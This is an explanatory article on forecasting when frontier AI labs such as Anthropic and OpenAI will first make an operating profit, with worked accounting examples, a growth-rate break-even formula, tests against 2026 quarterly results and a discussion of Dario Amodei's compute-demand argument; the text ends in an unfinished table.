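# Forecasting when frontier AI labs will make an operating profit from their revenue and cost growth

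## Operating profit and how AI labs earn and spend money

Frontier AI labs develop the most capable general-purpose AI models and sell access to them. The best-known standalone labs are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Both have grown very fast, but for nearly all of their history they have spent more than they earned and covered the difference with investors' money. Whether a lab can pay its own way depends on its operating profit, which is revenue minus all the costs of running the business, including research, before interest, tax and gains or losses on financing. A common way to estimate when a lab will make an operating profit is to compare the growth rates of its revenue and costs. If revenue grows faster than costs for long enough, it will overtake them.

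The results for 2026 only partly fit that pattern. Anthropic had an operating loss of roughly $1.67 billion in the first quarter, a figure derived from the prospectus for its initial public offering in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company then made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter, and had an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Its revenue rose throughout. OpenAI's revenue also rose, by almost half in the third quarter alone, but *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports an adjusted loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, or about $1.09 for each dollar of revenue. Adjusted measures of this kind usually leave out some costs.

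### Where the revenue comes from

Many individuals and office workers pay a lab a fixed monthly subscription. Software developers and larger companies mostly pay by use, at a price per million tokens (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a long one). In mid-2026 Claude Opus 5 cost $5 per million tokens it read and $25 per million tokens it wrote, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an interview with Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook. At those prices, a programmer pays $1.50 when a coding tool sends the model 200,000 tokens of code and gets 20,000 back.

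Pay-per-use revenue rises with the amount of work the model does, but a heavy subscriber pays the same as a light one and costs the lab more to serve, so is less profitable. Rolfes expects subscriptions to disappear for roughly this reason, though that is one analyst's guess.

Labs also sell through cloud platforms. Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Anthropic's models in their online marketplaces and keep a fee. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) explains that Anthropic counts the customer's whole payment as revenue and records the platform's fee as an expense. OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. Suppose customers pay for $100 million of a lab's services in a quarter, $20 million of it through a cloud platform that keeps $5 million, and the lab's total costs are $105 million including that fee. The lab loses $5 million under either method, but its revenue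 is $100 million by Anthropic's method and $95 million by OpenAI's. The choice of method doesn't affect profit, but it changes every ratio that uses revenue and may change growth rates, so comparisons of the two labs' revenue are only approximate.

Advertising is still a small source of revenue for AI labs, and Anthropic sells no ads. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, and in August it said that business was on course for $1 billion a year, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026).

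### Where the money goes

A lab's largest cost is compute, the chips and data-center capacity it rents or owns. Labs use compute for inference and training. Inference is running a finished model to answer users' requests, and its cost rises with sales. Training is the computing and research that produce a new model. Labs pay for training before the new model earns anything, and they also pay for experiments that fail.

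OpenAI spent $2.60 for each dollar of revenue in 2025, based on figures in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026). The journalist Ed Zitron saw the company's audited accounts, and the *Financial Times* verified them. The $2.60 consisted of 57 cents for cost of revenue (the direct cost of serving customers), $1.47 for research and development, 44 cents for sales and marketing, and 12 cents for administration. Because research and development alone cost more than the company's revenue, OpenAI would have made an operating loss even if serving customers had cost nothing. About half of the spending, $17.2 billion, went to Microsoft. OpenAI classed $10.6 billion of that as research and development, which Zitron believes was mostly the cost of training.

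Anthropic instead reports compute and infrastructure as a single expense. In the first half of 2026, that expense was 55 percent of revenue, based on the totals in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

Staff are also expensive, and labs pay them partly in shares. Paying in shares uses no cash, but it is still a cost because it reduces the other owners' stakes in the company. According to Rijo, Anthropic's share-based pay came to $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026 for about 5,300 employees, or more than $400,000 each.

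A full quarter for the invented lab might look like this:

| Line | $ million |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 |
| Inference for customers | −40 |
| Fees to cloud platforms | −5 |
| Training and research computing | −35 |
| Staff, paid in cash | −10 |
| Marketing | −5 |
| Pay in shares | −10 |
| **Operating loss** | **−5** |

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. Here the direct costs, inference and platform fees, total $45 million, so the gross margin is 55 percent. The lab would report 60 percent for the same business if it classed the platform fees as marketing. OpenAI's gross margin for 2025 works out at about 43 percent. Before Anthropic published its accounts, Rolfes estimated its gross margin at 44 percent and thought the company would need about 70 percent to meet its obligations.

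A lab can have a healthy gross margin and still lose a lot of money. The invented lab makes a gross profit of $55 million from serving its customers, then spends $60 million on everything else.

### Operating profit, adjusted profit, net profit and cash

Operating margin is operating profit as a share of revenue, so the invented lab's margin is −5 percent. Adjusted operating profit leaves out items the company chooses, usually pay in shares and some non-cash charges. If the lab leaves out its $10 million of pay in shares, it has an adjusted operating profit of $5 million and can truthfully announce an adjusted margin of 5 percent.

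Anthropic's adjusted operating profit for the third quarter also excludes $1.07 billion of pay in shares and $1.96 billion for a program that matches employees' charitable donations, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026). Adding both back to the operating loss of $567 million gives about $2.46 billion, the adjusted operating profit in Caijing's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026). The donation charge was more than three times the size of the loss. The return to a loss was therefore partly due to an item that has little to do with selling AI, although Anthropic blamed mostly expensive short-term compute.

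Net profit also takes into account interest, tax and gains or losses on financing. For AI labs, the financing items can be much larger than everything else, because the labs have raised money through convertible notes, which are loans that the investor can exchange for shares. When the company's value rises, the shares it may have to hand over are worth more, and it must record the increase as an expense even though no money leaves the company. Suppose the invented lab's notes rise in value by $50 million and it earns $2 million of interest on its savings. Its net loss is then $53 million, almost entirely because the company became more valuable.

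Cash flow is the money that actually moves in and out. Pay in shares and the revaluation of notes drop out of it, while advance payments from customers and purchases of equipment come in. If customers of the invented lab pay $4 million early and it buys $12 million of servers, its cash position changes as follows (in millions of dollars):

−5 (operating loss) + 10 (pay in shares) + 2 (interest) + 4 (early payments) − 12 (servers) = −1

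The lab has a cash burn of $1 million, meaning it spends $1 million more in cash than it takes in during the period. The cost of the servers will lower its operating result later, as the lab spreads that cost over the years it uses them.

These measures can differ widely for the same period. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million and a net loss of $80.7 billion, of which $72.4 billion came from revaluing notes and similar instruments. For the same period, Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, gives an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion and about $3.45 billion of cash left over after capital spending. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the company profitable and points to the cash flow, which is a defensible use of the word even though Anthropic made an operating loss.

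Operating profit seems the best of these measures for judging whether a lab's sales cover its costs. Net profit changes with the company's valuation, cash flow depends on the timing of payments, and adjusted profit omits compensation that the lab would otherwise have to pay in cash. But when revenue and costs are nearly equal, one unusual item, such as the donation charge, can determine whether the lab reports an operating profit or a loss.

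### Run-rate revenue and booked revenue

Booked revenue is what a company records in its accounts for a past period. Run-rate revenue is recent revenue, often one month's, scaled up to a full year. Labs tend to announce run-rate revenue, which is higher than booked revenue when a company is growing quickly.

Suppose the invented lab's $100 million in quarterly revenue came in as $28 million, $33 million and $39 million over the three months. Multiplying the last month by twelve gives an annual run-rate of $468 million, while multiplying the quarter by four gives $400 million. The revenue it booked over the past year would be lower still.

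The gap between run-rate and booked revenue is large. Anthropic put its run-rate at about $9 billion at the end of 2025, in an announcement quoted by Willison (2026), but its booked revenue for that year was $4.6 billion. OpenAI told investors that it ended September 2026 with about $50 billion of annualized revenue, but four times its third-quarter revenue is $40 billion. The gap shrinks as growth slows. Anthropic reported a run-rate of more than $65 billion in July 2026, and four times its booked revenue for the quarter that began that month is about $68 billion.

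Companies also follow no common rule for calculating run-rates. In its prospectus, Anthropic multiplies 28 days of pay-per-use revenue by 13 and adds 12 months of subscriptions. Other companies multiply the latest month's revenue by 12. Run-rates are also easier to get wrong than audited revenue. According to Landymore, the run-rate of about $50 billion that OpenAI reported in October was $20 billion below what it had told investors a month before.

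The serious mistake in forecasting a lab's first profit is to compare a run-rate with booked costs. The invented lab's quarterly costs, multiplied by four, are $420 million. Its run-rate of $468 million is higher, so the lab looks profitable, but it lost $5 million that quarter. The comparison uses revenue from the end of the quarter but costs from the whole quarter, and costs were presumably growing too, so they were probably higher by the end.

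### Terms used in forecasting

A compute commitment is a contract to pay for compute in future years, whether or not the lab needs it. If the invented lab agrees to pay $30 million a quarter for five years, it owes $600 million in total. Hardly any of this appears in its operating result when it signs. The costs appear quarter by quarter, even if customers leave. Tully counts about 70 percent of the value of Anthropic's main infrastructure contracts as impossible to cancel.

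The cost base is the set of costs that a forecaster subtracts from revenue, and their total. The invented lab's cost base is $105 million a quarter when all costs are included. A forecaster who leaves out pay in shares starts from $95 million, and on that cost base the lab is already in profit.

The growth gap is the logarithmic growth rate of revenue minus that of costs. A logarithmic growth rate is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new figure to the old one, and rates for successive quarters can be added together. If the lab's revenue rises next quarter from $100 million to $120 million, its revenue growth rate is ln 1.2, or about 0.182. If its costs rise from $105 million to $115.5 million, its cost growth rate is ln 1.1, or about 0.095, so the growth gap is about 0.087 per quarter.

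The break-even date is when revenue first equals costs. The invented lab has an operating loss of $5 million in one quarter and an operating profit of $4.5 million in the next, so it breaks even between the two.

A base rate is the share of comparable past cases in which something happened. If 8 of 20 earlier companies of similar size and growth made an operating profit within three years, the base rate is 40 percent.

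### Labs inside larger companies

Outsiders cannot work out the operating profit of Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models and competes with Anthropic and OpenAI, because its parent company, Alphabet, does not publish separate sales and profits for its AI investments. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta don't either, according to Axios' *We still don't know how, or if, AI makes money*. The nearest published figure is Google Cloud's operating margin, which rose to 35.6 percent in the second quarter from 20.7 percent a year earlier. But Google Cloud also has a large ordinary cloud computing business, sells compute to Anthropic and resells Anthropic's models, so the higher margin could reflect Anthropic's spending as easily as demand for Gemini. An HSBC analyst quoted by Axios estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI account for around half of the outstanding AI-related orders at Oracle, Amazon,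 Microsoft and Alphabet. Gemini also supports Google's search engine and other products, and any figure for what it earns there would depend on how Alphabet chose to divide the revenue.

That leaves Anthropic and OpenAI as the main test cases, but the evidence on them differs in quality. Anthropic's figures come from a public filing, while OpenAI's come from leaked documents and from people who heard what the company told investors.

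### Views on when profit will come

One view is that forecasters can calculate when a lab will first make an operating profit by extending its revenue and costs at their recent growth rates until they meet. Another is that profit depends on how well a lab predicted demand, since it has to contract for compute long before it knows how much its customers will buy. A more pessimistic view is that costs will rise as fast as revenue, because competition forces each lab to spend whatever it earns on its next model. Others think earlier software companies are the best guide, and would start with how long the fast-growing ones took to make an operating profit.

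## The view that growth rates can date the first profit

Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and about $4.6 billion in 2025, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). That is about ninefold growth in 2024 and twelvefold in 2025, and revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times what it had been a year earlier. Costs also grew quickly, but much less than revenue. Compute and infrastructure, the largest expense, roughly tripled in 2025, according to Almazora's *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (2026). If revenue grows about tenfold a year and the main cost only threefold, even a very large loss should soon disappear, and the two growth rates should be enough to estimate when.

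Forecasters have some reason to expect revenue to grow faster than costs. A lab can train a model once and sell it to any number of customers, so training costs need not rise with sales. The same is largely true of spending on research staff and administration. Inference costs do rise with sales, but more efficient models and fuller use of the chips can lower the cost of each request. The method is also simple, because forecasters need only current revenue, current costs and their growth rates, and don't have to predict how the technology will develop.

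### Deriving the break-even date

Let R₀ and C₀ be a company's revenue and costs in a starting quarter, and let g and h be their logarithmic growth rates per quarter. After t quarters, revenue is R₀·exp(gt) and costs are C₀·exp(ht). At the break-even date, t*, they are equal:

R₀·exp(gt*) = C₀·exp(ht*)

Dividing both sides by R₀·exp(ht*) leaves exp((g − h)t*) = C₀/R₀. Taking logarithms gives the formula:

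t* = ln(C₀/R₀) / (g − h)

The numerator is the logarithm of the cost ratio (costs divided by revenue), and the denominator is the growth gap. The invented lab from the previous section had revenue of $100 million, costs of $105 million and a growth gap of 0.087 per quarter, so it breaks even after ln 1.05 / 0.087 = 0.56 quarters, or about seven weeks.

For a company making a loss, the formula gives a future date only if the growth gap is positive. If the gap is zero, the cost ratio never changes and the company never breaks even. If the gap is negative, t* is negative, which means revenue and costs would have been equal at some past date and costs would have grown faster than revenue since then.

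The method doesn't require constant growth rates, which few people would expect of a young company. The company breaks even once its quarterly growth gaps add up to ln(C₀/R₀), so a forecaster can be wrong about every quarter and still get the date right, as long as the average gap is right.

### Why a company with large losses can be close to a profit

The break-even date depends on the logarithm of the cost ratio, which rises slowly as losses grow. The table shows how many quarters it takes to break even at several cost ratios and growth gaps.

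| Costs per $1 of revenue | Gap of 0.05 per quarter | Gap of 0.10 | Gap of 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.35 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| $2.00 | 13.9 | 6.9 | 1.8 |
| $2.76 | 20.3 | 10.2 | 2.6 |
| $5.00 | 32.2 | 16.1 | 4.1 |

A company that spends $5 for each dollar of revenue breaks even in about a year if its growth gap is 0.39, while one that spends $1.35 needs a year and a half if its gap is 0.05. For a given gap, doubling the cost ratio adds a delay of ln 2 divided by the gap, whatever the starting ratio. That delay is less than two quarters in the last column and about three and a half years in the first.

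The two main labs fit this pattern, because the size of their 2025 losses relative to revenue would have been a poor guide to which would make a profit first. Anthropic's operating expenses that year were $12.65 billion, according to Almazora, or $2.76 for each dollar of revenue, compared with $2.60 for OpenAI. Anthropic was slightly further from break-even by this measure, but it made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI still spent about $2.09 per dollar of revenue in the third quarter, even on adjusted figures.

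A company can break even while its costs are still rising quickly. In the quarter when Anthropic first made an operating profit, its costs rose by about $4.2 billion, but its revenue rose by $6.8 billion.

The loss in dollars can also keep growing until shortly before break-even. The loss after t quarters is C₀·exp(ht) − R₀·exp(gt). It grows while costs rise by more dollars than revenue does, and peaks when the cost ratio falls to g/h. Break-even comes ln(g/h)/(g − h) quarters later. At Anthropic's growth rates between the first and second quarters of 2026 (g = 0.893 and h = 0.503), that is about 1.5 quarters. A company on this path would report its largest loss less than five months before it broke even, so a record loss is weak evidence that profit is far away.

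Anthropic's actual losses followed roughly this course. In *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, Franzen (2026) reports an operating loss of $2.14 billion for the first half of 2025. Subtracting this from the full-year loss leaves about $5.9 billion for the second half, or nearly $3 billion a quarter. The loss then fell to $1.67 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and a profit followed.

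### How errors in the inputs change the date

The formula's numerator equals ln C₀ − ln R₀. If true costs are higher than the forecaster's figure by a small proportion e, the numerator rises by about e, and the break-even date moves later by about e/(g − h). For a given error, this delay depends only on the growth gap, g − h, and not on the size of the loss.

Suppose true costs are 10 percent higher than the forecaster's figure in every quarter from the start. The exact delay in quarters is ln 1.1, or about 0.095, divided by the gap. With a gap of 0.39, the delay is 0.24 quarters, or about three weeks. With a gap of 0.05, it is 1.9 quarters, or nearly six months. The choice of which costs to include can easily change the total by 10 percent, so it affects the forecast much more when the gap is small.

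Errors in revenue work the same way, but in the opposite direction. We can use the formula to measure the effect of comparing run-rate revenue with booked costs, the mistake described in the previous section. The invented lab's run-rate of $468 million is 17 percent higher than four times its quarterly revenue. With a growth gap of 0.087, using the run-rate moves the estimated break-even date 1.8 quarters earlier, so the lab appears to have reached break-even more than a quarter ago.

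The other input is the gap between the growth rates, g − h. The derivative of t* with respect to the gap is −ln(C₀/R₀)/(g − h)², which equals −t*/(g − h), so a small error in the gap moves the date by the error multiplied by t*/(g − h). Overestimating the gap by 10 percent therefore makes the predicted time to break-even about 10 percent too short. That is about a week if the company is 0.8 quarters from break-even, but more than half a year if it is six years away.

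Small gaps are also harder to measure. If a forecaster compares two successive quarters, an error of 1 percent in either quarter's costs changes the gap by about 0.01, which is negligible when the gap is 0.39 but a fifth of the gap when it is 0.05. For a company that spends $1.35 per dollar of revenue, a gap of 0.06 means five quarters to break-even, 0.05 means six, and 0.04 means seven and a half. Each further equal cut in the gap adds more time than the last, and at zero the company never breaks even. A forecaster who is unsure of a small gap should therefore probably give a later date than the formula gives for the best estimate of the gap, and include some chance that the company never breaks even.

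For example, OpenAI's cost ratio fell from 2.60 in 2025 to 2.09 in the third quarter of 2026. The midpoints of those periods are about 4.5 quarters apart, so the average growth gap was about 0.049 per quarter. At that pace OpenAI would break even about 15 quarters after August 2026, in mid-2030. But the 2025 ratio covers all operating costs, while the later one comes from an adjusted loss that probably leaves some out. If full costs in the third quarter were 10 percent higher than the adjusted figure, the cost ratio was 2.30, the average gap was only 0.028, and break-even would take about 30 quarters, until 2034. A 10 percent error doubles the estimated time to break-even because it makes both the starting point worse and the recent improvement smaller, so neither date deserves much confidence.

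### Anthropic's quarters in 2026

Anthropic's accounts allow a much better test, because revenue and costs crossed twice within a few months. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives revenue of $11,555 million for the second quarter and $16,956 million for the third, with the operating result for each. Sacra's *Anthropic* gives first-quarter revenue of $4,731 million. The first-quarter operating loss works out to $1,667 million, which is the first-half loss of $693 million plus the second-quarter profit of $974 million. Total costs for each quarter are revenue minus the operating result.

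| 2026, $ million | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,731 | 11,555 | 16,956 |
| Total costs | 6,398 | 10,581 | 17,523 |
| Operating result | −1,667 | 974 | −567 |
| Costs per $1 of revenue | $1.35 | $0.92 | $1.03 |
| Revenue growth on the quarter before | | 144% | 47% |
| Cost growth on the quarter before | | 65% | 66% |
| Growth gap | | 0.39 | −0.12 |

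In the first quarter the logarithm of the cost ratio was ln(6,398/4,731), or 0.302. Dividing this by the growth gap of 0.39 puts break-even 0.77 quarters later. If each quarter's total stands for the rate in the middle of that quarter, the starting point is mid-February and Anthropic broke even around April 26. Allowing for growth within each quarter moves the date to about May 1. Both dates fall in the second quarter, the first for which the company reported an operating profit.

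This calculation checks the arithmetic but is not a forecast, because it uses the second quarter's growth rates, which nobody had in March.

### What the formula would have given in advance

The accounts also contain enough data to reconstruct what a forecaster could have calculated earlier. The forecaster would have needed inside access, because Anthropic's costs for 2025 became public only in September 2026.

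At the end of 2025, a forecaster might have used annual growth. Revenue had risen 11.9-fold and compute costs about threefold. If total costs had grown as fast as compute costs, the growth gap was about 1.38 per year. With a cost ratio of 2.76, the formula puts break-even 0.74 years after the middle of 2025, in late March 2026. Allowing for growth within the year moves the date to mid-May. The actual crossing was between those dates. The result doesn't depend much on the assumption about costs. If total costs had grown fourfold, the simpler calculation would still have given early June.

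This is the best evidence in Anthropic's accounts for extrapolating from growth rates. The company had lost more than $8 billion in the year, yet a calculation with four rounded numbers would have roughly predicted when its first profitable quarter would come.

But a forecaster with more detailed figures would have done far worse. Between the first and second halves of 2025, revenue rose 194 percent, from $1.16 billion to $3.42 billion, while total costs rose 183 percent, from $3.30 billion to $9.35 billion. The growth gap was therefore only about 0.04 per half-year. With costs still 2.73 times revenue, the formula puts break-even about 13 years away, in late 2038. Most of the difference came from costs other than compute, which more than quadrupled, from just under $1 billion to about $4.3 billion.

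Both forecasts use sound accounts and the same formula, but their dates are more than 12 years apart. The annual figures happened to give the better answer. Forecasters could not easily have known that in advance, since they usually have good reason to prefer more recent data.

With one more quarter of data, the formula gives a break-even date of about April 14, 2026, less than three weeks too early. In the first quarter of 2026, costs were 37 percent above their quarterly average for the second half of 2025, and revenue was 176 percent above its average for that half. The midpoints of the quarter and the half-year are 1.5 quarters apart, so the growth gap was about 0.47 per quarter. Because the gap was large and the company was already near break-even, errors in the inputs could shift the date only slightly.

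The forecast covered only two months, so its success is less impressive than it sounds. It would still have been useful, because a reader who knew only that Anthropic had lost $1.67 billion in the first quarter might well have expected another large loss in the second.

### Why the first profit did not last

If the same forecaster had tried again at the end of June, extending the latest growth rates by one more quarter, the forecast for the third quarter would have been costs of $17.50 billion, revenue of $28.2 billion and an operating profit of $10.7 billion. Actual costs were $17.52 billion, almost exactly as forecast, but revenue was $11.3 billion lower than forecast, and Anthropic made a loss.

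Few people would have expected revenue to grow by 144 percent again, and Anthropic cautions in its prospectus that its growth will not continue at comparable rates. A more careful forecaster might have halved the logarithmic growth rate of revenue, which gives growth of about 56 percent for the quarter, and would still have forecast a small profit of about $0.6 billion. At its actual costs, Anthropic needed revenue to grow by 52 percent to break even in the third quarter, but revenue grew by 47 percent.

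Costs grew at almost the same rate in both quarters, and Anthropic made a profit when revenue grew faster than costs and a loss after revenue growth slowed. The similarity in cost growth is partly a coincidence, because the third-quarter total includes the charge for matching employees' donations. Without that charge, costs would have grown by about 47 percent, the same as revenue, and Anthropic would have kept a modest operating profit. The growth gap would still have fallen from 0.39 to about zero, entirely because revenue growth fell.

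Revenue growth had been uneven. Fortune (2026) gives revenue of $787 million for the second quarter of 2025, and Rijo gives $1,382 million for the third. Subtracting these from Sacra's nine-month and full-year totals leaves about $376 million for the first quarter and $2,040 million for the fourth. Quarterly growth from the second quarter of 2025 through the third quarter of 2026 was therefore about 109, 76, 48, 132, 144 and 47 percent. Extending the latest quarterly rate would have missed both the acceleration after the end of 2025 that brought the first profit and the slowdown after June 2026 that ended it. The yearly totals look much steadier because they average over these swings.

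The formula dates the point at which revenue overtakes costs, but costs can later overtake revenue again. The logarithm of Anthropic's cost ratio fell from 0.302 in the first quarter to −0.088 in the second, then rose to 0.033 in the third. If costs and revenue moved smoothly between the middles of those quarters, costs overtook revenue again around July 21, after about twelve weeks of profit. The real path was surely less smooth, because a large one-time charge doesn't build up evenly. The second quarter was Anthropic's only profitable one in the seven quarters through the end of September, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

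Anthropic had expected this might happen. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) reports that when the company told investors in the spring that its first operating profit was coming, it also warned that spending on data centers could bring back losses in later quarters. The profit was larger than the company had projected, according to Rijo's *Anthropic's first profitable quarter came with a $66.3bn net loss* (2026), but the warning was still right.

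Fairly small changes can move a company this close to break-even from profit to loss. Nolan reports that Anthropic estimated that price reductions and contractual discounts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, slightly more than the operating loss of $567 million. Customers would presumably have bought less at the old prices, so the company might still have made a loss without the cuts and discounts.

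The forecast depends on the period over which the growth gap is measured. A forecaster could reasonably average the gap over a longer period to reduce the effect of one bad quarter. Over the two intervals from the first quarter of 2026 to the third, Anthropic's average growth gap was 0.13. If that average continues, the company will return to an operating profit in the fourth quarter, with a margin of about 10 percent. If the latest gap of −0.12 continues instead, it will have an operating loss of about 17 percent of revenue, and the formula will give no future break-even date. Choosing between these forecasts requires some idea of why revenue growth slowed while costs kept rising, which can't be learned from the growth rates alone.

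## The view that profit depends on how well a lab predicted demand

In February 2026, several months before Anthropic made its first profit, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel why profits might come and go. He said that a lab makes a profit when it has underestimated demand and a loss when it has overestimated it (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*).

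On this view, a lab has to choose how much compute to pay for long before it knows how much its customers will want, because building or reserving a data center takes one to two years, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026). Once the capacity arrives, the lab pays for all of it regardless of sales. It uses as much as customers need for inference and the rest for research, so demand largely determines the split.

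Patel had assumed that a lab, like a typical young company, would invest for years, reach a large scale and then become profitable. Amodei thought labs have no single turning point of this kind. A lab could make a profit one year, order too much compute for the next and lose money again.

### A lab that pays $100 billion for compute

Amodei illustrated the argument with numbers that he said were not exact. A lab pays $100 billion a year for compute and expects to use half of it for inference. Each dollar spent on inference supports $3 of revenue. If the forecast is right, revenue is $150 billion and profit is $50 billion.

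Under the same assumptions, demand that produces R billion dollars of revenue requires R/3 billion of inference, which leaves 100 − R/3 billion for research. The operating result is R − 100 billion.

| Revenue, $ billion | Compute for inference | Compute left for research | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 30 | 70 | −10 |
| 100 | 33 | 67 | 0 |
| 150 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 210 | 70 | 30 | 110 |

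The lab's costs are the same in every row, so each extra dollar of revenue adds a dollar of profit. The lab loses $10 billion if demand is 40 percent below the forecast, and its profit more than doubles if demand is 40 percent above it. But the lab in the most profitable row also has the least compute for developing its next model, so a very high profit could be followed by weaker sales.

This example also shows that Amodei's rule is too simple. The hypothetical lab breaks even at revenue of $100 billion, a third below its forecast, so it can overestimate demand somewhat and still make a profit. In general, a lab with a correct forecast makes a profit if its gross margin is higher than the share of its compute that goes to research. Here the gross margin is two-thirds and the research share is half. If the gross margin were also half, the lab would break even with a correct forecast, and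 any overestimate would cause a loss.

On this view, if a lab always predicted demand correctly and kept the same split, its compute costs would grow as fast as its revenue, so the growth gap would be zero and its margin would stay the same every year. A positive gap would mean that demand was growing faster than the lab had expected. A forecaster who extended the gap into the future would be assuming that the lab would keep underestimating demand. But a lab that has just run short of compute will probably order more, which will narrow the gap or reverse it.

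The model leaves out staff, marketing, platform fees and pay in shares. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's costs other than compute were about $8.0 billion, or 49 cents per dollar of revenue. If the hypothetical lab's other costs were the same share of revenue, it would lose about $24 billion even with a perfect forecast. The model also covers only one year, so it omits any customers a lab might later lose by cutting research.

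Forecasting errors alone don't easily explain losses that Anthropic planned two years ahead. Amodei said that a lab that predicted demand exactly would be profitable every year, but Patel noted that Anthropic had told investors to expect profits only from 2028. Amodei answered that his numbers described the industry as it would be in a year or two, and that for now each new model cost far more to train than the last. By his account, then, a lab can also lose money because it is increasing its spending on training.

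### The danger of ordering too much

Amodei used a more extreme example to explain why Anthropic did not buy as much compute as it could. The company's annualized revenue had grown about tenfold a year and was roughly $10 billion at the end of 2025. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion a year later. A lab that trusted the trend might order $1 trillion of compute a year, for five years, starting at the end of 2027. If revenue grew only fivefold a year, it would be $250 billion by then, a quarter of the annual bill. Amodei said that even revenue of $800 billion would bankrupt the lab.

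That last claim depends on the lab committing all of its expected revenue to compute, whereas the hypothetical lab in the table committed only two-thirds. At that ratio, a lab expecting $1 trillion in revenue would order $667 billion of compute, and actual revenue of $800 billion would leave it with $133 billion before other costs. Fivefold growth would still ruin the lab, which would lose more than $400 billion a year.

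A longer lead time makes the problem worse because errors in the growth rate compound. Suppose a lab expects its revenue to grow tenfold a year and commits two-thirds of the expected revenue to compute. If it orders one year ahead, revenue has to grow at least 6.7-fold to cover the compute. If it orders two years ahead, revenue has to grow at least 8.2-fold a year.

A lab that orders too little compute loses some sales and research, but ordering too much could end the company. A careful lab should therefore order less than it would need under its central forecast. Amodei said Anthropic had done so, and that its purchases would cover strong growth but not another full tenfold increase. Patel asked whether Anthropic expected profits because it was systematically buying too little compute. Amodei denied this and said demand was hard to predict. But a lab that deliberately orders less than it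 expects to need should make a profit more often than it would from forecasting errors alone, so Patel seems at least partly right.

A forecaster who accepts Amodei's argument can still estimate the probability of a profit in a given year. The hypothetical lab makes a loss if revenue is less than two-thirds of the forecast, which is an error below about −0.41 in the natural logarithm of revenue. Suppose these errors are normally distributed around zero. The chance of a loss is then about 9 percent if their standard deviation is 0.3, and about 25 percent if it is 0.6.

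Amodei also told Patel that Anthropic could be profitable in 2026 if revenue grew fast enough. The company had an operating loss of $1.26 billion over the first three quarters, so it will make a profit for the year only if its fourth-quarter profit is larger than that.

### Whether a lab should spend the surplus on research

Patel objected that Amodei treated the share of compute spent on research as fixed. If AI is improving quickly and more compute would make it improve faster, a lab should put more than half of its compute into research and make no profit. A company that keeps a profit is in effect admitting that others could do more with the money, which is odd for a lab that expects its research to transform the economy.

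Amodei replied that research spending has diminishing returns. A model's performance improves roughly with the logarithm of the compute used to train it, so each doubling of compute brings a similar gain. Adding $20 billion to a research budget of $50 billion gives about half a doubling, while adding it to a budget of $5 billion gives about 2.3 doublings. Amodei thought that a lab already spending $50 billion on research might do better to use the extra money to serve customers or hire engineers. Patel answered that diminishing returns could still be very high.

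Diminishing returns to research don't by themselves determine whether a lab makes a profit. Suppose that research spending of x is worth V·ln(x) to a lab. An extra dollar of research then adds V/x of value, so the lab should keep spending until x equals V. If V rises in proportion to revenue, research will take a constant share of revenue, much as Amodei expects, but that share could be large or small. The hypothetical lab makes a profit only if the share is less than two-thirds, and Patel's objection is, in effect, that it could be higher.

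OpenAI's accounts give Patel some support, because the company spent more on research and development in 2025 than it earned in revenue. Some of that spending may have been on compute that OpenAI had hoped to use for customers, but OpenAI would have had to overestimate demand enormously for this to explain most of it.

Amodei also argued that competition would limit research spending without eliminating profit. A lab that put everything into training would have no revenue and could not raise money for more compute, while one that stopped training would lose its customers to better models. He expected three or four large labs to survive, as in cloud computing. With so few competitors, each company can hold back its investment enough to keep some profit, which economists call a Cournot equilibrium. Patel pointed out that the industry already had three leading labs and that they were losing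 money.

### Planned and actual growth in 2026

In February Amodei guessed that Anthropic's tenfold growth would slow somewhat during the year, but it sped up. VentureBeat reports that he told Anthropic's developer conference in May that the company was short of compute because it had planned for tenfold annual growth and seen 80-fold. According to Fortune (2026), the 80-fold figure was annualized from first-quarter growth in revenue and usage.

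Expressing growth as an annual rate makes the forecasting error look larger than it was. Tenfold growth a year is 1.78-fold a quarter, and 80-fold growth a year is about threefold a quarter. If the plan was accurate at the start of the quarter, demand was therefore about 68 percent above it by the end. That is still a large error for three months, and it is larger than any in the table above.

The quarterly accounts allow a rough test of whether Anthropic made a profit because it underestimated demand. The table below compares Anthropic's revenue with what it would have been if it had grown tenfold a year from the fourth quarter of 2025. The compute figures come from the third-quarter expense and its growth, both given in *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), and from the first-half total.

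| 2026, $ million | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
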